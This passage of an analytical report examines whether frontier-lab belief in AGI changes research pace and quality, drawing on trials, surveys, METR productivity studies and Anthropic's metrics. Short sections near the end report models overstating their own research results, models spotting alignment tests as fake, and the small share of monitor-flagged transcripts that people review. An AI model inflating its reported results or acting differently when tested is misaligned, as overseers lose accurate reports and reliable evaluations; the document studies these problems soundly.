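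They saved time mainly by asking very little of busy hospital staff. Almost anyone in hospital with proven or suspected COVID-19 could join, and the local doctor decided which of the treatments were suitable. The main outcome was whether the patient died. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that the organisers took this approach from ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart-attack treatments that had succeeded by minimising the work of enrolling each patient.

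They also tested several drugs under one protocol, with one data system and one group of patients receiving usual care. Testing four drugs on 2,000 patients each takes 16,000 patients if every drug has its own comparison group of the same size, but 10,000 if they share one. When the investigators had an answer on one drug, they could stop testing it and add another. By the time *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* came out, they had finished testing three treatments and were studying four others in the same hospitals.

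Randomisation kept doctors from giving the drug mainly to younger or stronger patients, who would have done better anyway. Without it, a large sample would only have made the biased estimate more precise. With randomisation, a large sample keeps chance differences between the groups small.

The dexamethasone comparison had 2,104 patients on the drug and 4,321 on usual care. If about a quarter of patients die, that comparison measures the difference in death rates to within about 2 percentage points. The median COVID-19 paper that Quinn and colleagues reviewed had 96 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, the margin would be about 17 points, so researchers could not tell a drug that saved three patients in every hundred from a useless one.

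The RECOVERY investigators left out some usual precautions. Doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug, which can distort patients' reports of pain but has little effect on whether a death is recorded. The investigators also announced major results in the media and in preprints before peer review. Many of the weak papers in Jung's sample, by contrast, had passed peer review in under two weeks. A lab that thinks it has no time for journals can cite RECOVERY as support for releasing results before peer review only if the lab's own study contains strong checks.

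RECOVERY is also a single case that people remember because it succeeded. It had a national health service, an existing network of research staff, many patients and a clear outcome to measure, which was whether each patient died within 28 days. AI researchers have some of these advantages, since they can often rerun an experiment thousands of times. A lab could build a shared system that compares several safety methods with the same unprotected model on randomly assigned tasks, with the measure of success fixed beforehand. Finding a measure as clear as death would be harder. A deceptive model may pass every test, so running many tests could produce a precise but wrong result.

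### Strong cultures in stable and volatile industries

While these studies of urgent science measured individual projects, Jesper Sørensen's 2002 study of strong corporate cultures followed whole companies in a broad range of industries. He asked whether companies whose members strongly share values and norms have more reliable financial performance, meaning it varies less from year to year. For example, two companies might both average a 10% return, but one stays between 9% and 11% while the other swings between 2% and 18%.

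In fairly stable industries, companies with strong cultures performed more steadily than others. In volatile industries, this advantage disappeared. Sørensen had predicted this, reasoning that people who share assumptions can make small improvements without much argument but find it harder to notice when those assumptions have gone out of date. His result fits Van den Steen's prediction that agreement leads to fewer experiments, though Sørensen measured financial results, not experiments.

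In the stable industries, steady profits could also cause strong cultures rather than result from them, because a company with steady profits can keep the same managers and habits for years. In volatile industries, outside shocks make every company's results vary, so culture could help there too but the benefit would be harder to detect.

Sørensen also measured each company's culture only once, which would be a serious problem if cultures changed quickly. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, found that companies with strong or weak cultures tended to stay that way over the next decade, and that most of the differences between companies seemed to date from around their founding. If AI companies are similar, a lab founded around the expectation of AGI may keep that culture long after its founders leave.

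Frontier labs work in a very volatile industry, so Sørensen's results suggest that a strong culture will not make their performance more dependable, but not that it will make their research worse. A lab may not want steady results, because one major discovery can make up for many failed projects. Sørensen also studied how strongly people share a culture, regardless of its content. A lab whose staff all expect their methods to be obsolete within a year might cope with change better than a company whose staff all believe in traditional methods. But the lab's staff could still all fail to foresee what will replace their methods.

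### Rewards for speed and built-in checks

Whether urgency harms quality appears to depend on who rewards speed and whether checking is part of the work. Among structures submitted to the same archive, quality fell more steeply as a project's potential rose for university biologists, whose careers depended on publishing first, than for genomics groups. During the pandemic, scientists had strong reasons to hurry whatever they were studying. The RECOVERY trial's investigators could do so safely because they had decided how to assign patients and what to count before they knew the results.

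A check also has to affect what happens next. Since 2013, the Protein Data Bank has required an automatic quality report before a team submits an X-ray structure, but a team with a poor score can still submit. A safety evaluation that managers can read and ignore has the same weakness.

Structural biologists once had a different solution. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let that team finish the structure. Hill and Stein think this kind of rule could work wherever the early stage of a project is uncertain and the later stage mostly needs time. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. AI labs could try something similar for safety research by agreeing that whoever first reports a promising method gets six months to test it properly. This would be harder with new models, because the team that waits could lose customers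 as well as credit.

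## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

AI researchers have described their expectations about AGI in surveys and interviews, and their answers differ a good deal depending on where they work.

### What lab staff and academics expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to discuss what would happen if AI took over AI research. Twenty-five agreed, and each talked for 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

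AI that could do AI research might design better successors, which could then improve AI even faster. Only two participants clearly rejected this possibility. Twenty counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least some of the lab researchers fear something AI companies are trying to build.

The participants disagreed more about how hard it would be to get there. Most of the lab researchers thought step-by-step improvements would be enough, while the former lab researchers had mixed views. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that only new ideas could remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the field, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

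Groups this small can differ by chance. Suppose 6 of the 7 lab researchers and 4 of the 9 academics had called the path clear. If workplace made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 12% of the time.

All the lab researchers reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself, which they said their leaders encouraged. One was impressed that the leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI join in. This is much milder than Sutskever's chants, because employees who are invited to discuss a danger are free to doubt it, though they may still guess which answer their leader prefers.

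Academics described nearly the opposite pressure. A PhD student said that anyone who raises such ideas at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics feared for their funding. If some academics hide their belief in fast progress and some lab staff hide their doubts, the two groups will sound further apart than they are, an outcome that Li and Van den Steen's theory of social norms allows.

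### Why their expectations differ

Some participants attributed the difference to first-hand experience. A former lab researcher said that people inside remember what models could do two and four years ago, along with the arguments for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. If that happens, outsiders would have less of this experience, and the two groups' forecasts could move further apart even if both reason well from the evidence they have.

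But experience can't be the whole explanation. Chinese companies also train strong models, yet participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism about explosive progress. A professor from China said that companies there mostly want to use AI to make money.

Lab researchers themselves mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs. The more sceptical participants pointed to money, because a lab that depends on investors has a reason to exaggerate. This explains a company's public statements better than an employee's anonymous answers, although an employee who owns shares may find the exaggeration easy to believe. Academics have incentives too, and one professor said of university culture that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

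Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so the interviews cannot show how much each explanation contributes. A better study would follow PhD students who are applying for jobs. If those who join labs already expected AGI sooner than their classmates did, selection is part of the explanation. If they start to expect it sooner only after they arrive, something at the lab is changing their views.

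The sample also probably contains more people who think about AI improving itself than a random sample would. Seven participants came from a search for papers on the subject, eight from conference workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so a second reader might have found different ones. For the comparisons between workplaces, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude sort each person's position. Small choices in sorting can change the results. The paper's headline figure is that 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced systems internal, but in the comparison by workplace, only 10 of the 20 people with a clear view expected labs to do so.

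### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

An earlier survey had more respondents and more direct questions about safety work. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses (about 10%). About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

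| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

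Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Engineers and researchers in industry were the most likely to think the risks are overstated, but the least likely to say that safety work wastes time. These views are compatible, because much safety work also makes a product more reliable. However, the gap between industry and academics on the value of safety work is only 0.4 points and could easily be due to chance (rough interval −0.3 to 1.1).

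The 17% figure is a poor estimate of how many researchers think safety work slows a lab down. The statement combines two claims, so someone who believes safety work takes a lot of time but is well worth it would have to disagree with it. Field's respondents also gave a general opinion, and some may never have worked beside a safety team.

Safety researchers stand out much more clearly, but there were very few of them. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which fits a group of seven. Most came from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field was also a fellow. The industry group probably had about fourteen people, and its doubts about existing methods are very different from the confidence of the frontier-lab researchers in the later interviews. The questions and dates differ, but the main divide may be between frontier labs and everyone else, rather than between companies and universities.

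Field also tested respondents' knowledge of the ideas behind AI safety and found that 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being shut down. Among people who knew a fair amount about methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with these ideas. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, so the pattern could arise even if reading changed nobody's mind.

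The survey included a small experiment on this point. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of safety concerns by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI. Concern about AI rose slightly afterwards, but the data could not show that the texts caused the rise. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest change. Still, circulating an essay probably wouldn't do much to make a lab's staff take risk seriously.

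### Why people build something they fear

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, has had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, asking how hopeful or fearful they are about AI. She described their answers in an 80,000 Hours interview that Qureshi recorded in June 2026.

Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea, and most expected AI to displace many workers within a few years. She also said it was not unusual for lab researchers to put the chance that AI kills everybody at around 10%. A few lab employees issued public warnings in 2026, but most of the people Sun describes kept building AI.

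The most common reason they gave was the belief that AI, if it goes well, will end disease and make goods so cheap that people no longer need to work. Many also think somebody will build superintelligence regardless. A worried researcher at Anthropic can reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would keep going if Anthropic stopped, so she may as well stay and try to make the technology safer. Some want to own shares in an AI company before their labour loses its value. Sun has also met a few prominent people in the wider AI community who don't mind if humans lose control, or would prefer it, but she thinks this view is uncommon inside labs.

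These motives should affect research differently. Someone who hopes for cures has reason both to hurry and to get the result right. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable sees little point in slowing down alone, but could still work on safety. Someone who mainly wants their shares to gain value before AGI arrives benefits from whatever raises the share price, which may be a product launch rather than a discovery. All three could give the same answer in a survey that covered only timelines.

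Conviction may also change the direction of research outside the labs. A friend of Sun's at Berkeley told her that about half of her PhD cohort had decided to graduate early and join AI labs, and had chosen dissertation topics to help them get hired. This is a second-hand account of one cohort, but if the pattern is common, universities are losing some of the people who could have checked the labs' work or asked questions that no company would fund.

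Sun's account has no counts or published transcripts, and some of the researchers were her friends. It shows that these motives exist, but not how many people have them. She is wary of what executives say in public, because an executive who cares little about safety may claim to care to recruit researchers who do. She believes that most capabilities researchers want their models to behave as intended, and notes that badly behaved models are hard to sell.

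### How accurate the forecasts have been

Lab staff often hold strong beliefs about the future, so it matters whether those beliefs have come true. Many of these beliefs, such as Sutskever's belief in 2023 that AGI was imminent, cannot be checked because they don't include a date.

OpenAI made a more specific prediction in autumn 2025, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028 (The Information, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). This counts as a correct prediction, but OpenAI judged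 the result by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026), and it could work to make the prediction come true.

One lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues made a testable forecast. The researcher assumed that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every four months, and guessed that five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours of human work, which points to spring 2027.

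Outsiders have a longer forecasting record, and they have mostly underestimated AI capabilities. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. The same people expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

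After the olympiad result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should have favoured the specialists by odds of nearly four to one. This is some reason to trust people close to the technology, but both groups had considered the result very unlikely.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and the underestimates have continued. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The model solved 5 of 15 problems, so one problem more or less would have changed its score by almost seven percentage points.

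In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)). The same experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. By their definition, AGI would have to outperform a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

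*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that computer scientists, industry professionals and the other specialists on the panel made broadly similar forecasts. Such broad categories could hide a difference limited to a few frontier labs.

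### Whether belief in AGI makes people better forecasters

A survey of 421 people, many of them fairly new to AI work, comes closer to testing conviction. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10%. They also predicted AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their predictions with the outcomes.

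| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
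| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents' forecasts for the next year were accurate on most of the tests, but they badly underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the tests as those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

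The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated. Some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions, about 77% of those ranges contained it, though only 58% did on the revenue question. The participants were volunteers who mostly found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Epoch AI did not report separate scores for lab staff, who have private information and more at stake.

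Accuracy on short-term forecasts is weak evidence of being right on the larger questions. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between accuracy so far and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A lab researcher who correctly predicted last year's test scores is somewhat more credible about next year's, but she could still be wrong that AGI is three years away.

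A lab that is right about the pace of progress toward AGI could still put its effort into the wrong method. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with 17 safety experts, Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He thought people might be making the same mistake about language models.

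Agreement within a lab is less reassuring than it seems. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancelled out. If 25 people make independent errors of equal size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they read the same things and talk to each other, averaging reduces it by only 28%. Some of the experts McLean interviewed said the safety community's mistakes included insularity and too little independent thought, though they did not agree on which mistakes mattered most.

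### What researchers cannot report about their own work

None of these interviews and surveys measured the pace or quality of anyone's research. Field and colleagues did ask participants whether their coworkers discussed AI improving itself, and sometimes whether they treated it as a thought experiment or as part of serious planning. But a lab's leaders encouraging the discussion doesn't show whether anyone cancelled a project, added a check or moved to a safety team because of it.

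People can report some effects of their beliefs more accurately than others. A researcher knows roughly how many hours she works and whether she has changed projects, but not how many errors she has missed. If urgency leads her to check less, she will find fewer errors and may conclude that her work has improved. Her account of her motives is also uncertain, since someone who joined a lab for the salary may sincerely say two years later that she came because AGI was near.

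Surveys could be more informative if researchers answered the same questions every few months and let analysts link their answers to project records. Analysts could then see whether researchers whose timelines shorten go on to start shorter projects or run fewer repeat experiments. Comparing each researcher with her own past would control for lasting differences between believers and sceptics, such as ability. It would not show whether the change in belief caused the change in work, because a new model can shorten a researcher's timelines and speed up her coding in the same week.

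## Measured output and what staff believe about it

In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers misjudged whether their work had become faster or slower. A change in speed is presumably easier for a researcher to notice than her own missed errors, which she can't count.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source software. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in ability could not explain the result.

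Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), a result that METR (2026) restated in an update.

These skilled people were judging work they did every day, and on average they got both the direction and the size of the effect wrong. Prompting an AI and correcting what it writes may be less tiring than writing code, and people might mistake saved effort for saved time. The trial was small and its tools are now long out of date, so it doesn't show how much AI helps today. It is still a good reason to measure people's speed before accepting their own account of it.

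### When developers won't work without AI

METR ran the study again with newer tools, starting in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

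The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, although both of the new intervals include no change. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

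Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. It saves her 20% of her time overall, but if she submits to the experiment only the six that AI doesn't speed up, the results will show no saving.

So the developers' belief in AI distorted the data METR needed to test that belief. Their refusals are weak evidence of a large gain, since developers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, compared an overall speed-up of about 6% with one of 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high figures.

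Task times have also become harder to interpret. Some developers work on something else while an AI agent runs, so they can't say how long each task took. Others take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time she once needed for one is ten times as fast, but if only one of them was worth having, her work is no more valuable than before.

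### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic has published far larger numbers about its own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 90% of the code that enters the company's shared codebase. This figure measures authorship, so it would be just as high if Claude wrote exactly what engineers would otherwise have written and nobody finished anything sooner.

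Code per person is closer to a measure of pace. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In its October 2026 securities filing, it reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The baselines differ, but if research had grown in step with code, the company would have done several times as much research in the summer as in the spring, and no other published measure suggests that it did.

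To estimate how much research Claude leads, Anthropic uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of work under close human direction. Anthropic put more than 90% of its research and development at that level or above. The share that Claude led, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

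Anthropic's own models rated the work for this estimate. Because Claude has a large part in nearly all of it, the 26% depends heavily on how those models distinguish collaborating from leading. The scale also records only who did the work, so a project that Claude leads can still answer a trivial question or reach a wrong conclusion.

The number of agents is an even poorer guide. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, but Pistillo and colleagues also quote its finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply.

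### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic models, the eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

In a simple model of this kind,

research = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

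where *a* measures how much code matters. If code and other work matter equally, *a* is 0.5, and eight times as much code with no change in the rest produces about 2.8 times as much research. If *a* is one-third, research doubles.

Readers of Kwa's note discussed a stricter model, in which every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half a researcher's time and now takes none, she can do twice as many projects, so she will write at most twice as much code. Eight times as much code can't come from doing more of the same projects. She may be replacing other work with code, for example by running ten quick tests instead of thinking for a day, or much of the extra code may add nothing to the research.

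One reader reports that their product development team now tries more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. If AI research works the same way, a lab could run many more experiments and learn only slightly more.

A line count also doesn't measure the quality of the code. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Newer agents may do better.

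### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models themselves were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try out the models. They also saw data on training and computing power, and the company's forecasts for a future model. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

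METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that different assumptions about how hard the tests are gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

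When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the tests. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, writing that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

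METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought hiring and other factors unrelated to AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though this judgement is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

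Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

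The assessment also allows a rare comparison between what a lab believed and what an outsider measured. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, though not twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the report it showed METR privately, where it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

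Some well-informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The people at Anthropic who felt that research was speeding up were right about the direction, unlike the developers in 2025.

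### How a twelvefold speed-up could fit a doubled pace

Staff may still have been wrong about how much AI sped them up. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Anthropic's earlier staff surveys also drew criticism. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from February and objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A later survey reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised the possibility that this figure was "mostly capturing vibes". On the LessWrong page of a user called wunan, a commenter rejected a similar survey because of METR's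 2025 trial.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the staff could be roughly right. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling a lab's progress requires speeding up its researchers much more than twofold.

Models improve partly because of larger training runs and partly because of better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, then methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

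Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not change, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double or triple output. Good ideas also become harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times to account for this, with a wide margin either way, which is close to the staff's 12.

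The match is weaker support for the staff's estimates than it looks, because the result is very sensitive to its inputs. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by 1.3 times, and better methods previously contributed half of that progress, methods now improve 1.6 times as fast. The same square-root rule then implies that researchers work about 2.6 times as fast, before any allowance for harder ideas. In that case, a poll average of 12 would be more than four times too high. METR's evidence is consistent with either case, so it doesn't show whether staff judge their own speed accurately.

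### Models that overstate their own results

These estimates all concern AI that helps people do research. Epoch AI tested whether models could do some of it alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave them a problem that human researchers had recently made progress on with a new training technique, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on this technique and had to discover something comparable. They could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

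The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method. Owen and Bye's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", refers to the models' write-ups, which overstated what they had achieved.

Another team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most earlier tests used narrow tasks with easily verified results, which can make agents look closer to replacing researchers than they are. The evidence here covers three research questions in all and comes from mid-2026 models,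 so later ones may do better.

A lab researcher who manages a dozen agents probably reads their summaries more often than their code. If the summaries are exaggerated, she will think her work is going faster than it is. Van den Steen's model predicts that colleagues who share her optimism will see little reason to test it.

AI can also make testing faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models given the code and data from a set of published papers reproduced about 20% of the results in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. In the earlier example, a team that thought AGI was imminent skipped a check that would prevent 3 units of harm because it would take a week worth 4 units. If AI cut the check to half a day, it would be worth running whatever the team believed about AGI. But rerunning a paper's code will not reveal that the experiment was designed to answer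 the wrong question.

### How much is left for conviction to explain

Anthropic's output has clearly risen, and its staff believe that AI is changing their work and the world. But the belief may not have caused the rise, because the tools also improved and the company added staff and computing power over the same period.

Suppose, as a rough calculation from METR's figures, that the pace of work has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Everything else, including hiring, then accounts for 20%, so a stronger shared belief in AGI could have added at most 20% to the old pace. That happens to be about how much more work people did in the tumour-labelling experiment when they knew its purpose. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, the limit rises to 50%.

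Even that allowance holds only if conviction grew. Frontier-lab staff already expected AGI before October 2025, and an unchanged belief can't explain why progress sped up. Conviction can also slow a lab down, as it may have when Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026.

A more serious weakness of the calculation is that belief may affect how much a company gets from its AI tools. A company that expects AI to take over research has a reason to build agents for its own staff early and provide plenty of computing power. METR would count the resulting speed-up as AI's contribution, even though a more sceptical company might have gained much less from the same models.

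A lab could study this with a variant of the staggered demonstrations in which teams use the new model instead of just watching it, and report each week how soon they expect AGI. If a team's timelines shortened only after its own work sped up, that would suggest the tools changed its beliefs. If the teams that already had the shortest timelines gained the most from the same model, their belief might be helping them use it, or they might just be better programmers.

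### Safety research is missing from the figures

Anthropic's figures for code and for research that Claude leads do not separate safety from capabilities, and METR's estimate covers only capabilities. There is no known comparable public measurement of a frontier lab's safety research output. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have shown whether safety's share of computing power was growing, though not how much safety research resulted.

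Counting safety papers would have the same weakness as counting lines of code, and counting safety tests might be worse. The November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the test setting looks fake. A lab could therefore run twice as many alignment tests as last year and learn less from them.

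People also review very little of what automatic monitoring finds. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the monitors flagged transcripts ten times faster, people would not understand any more of the incidents unless they also reviewed them faster.

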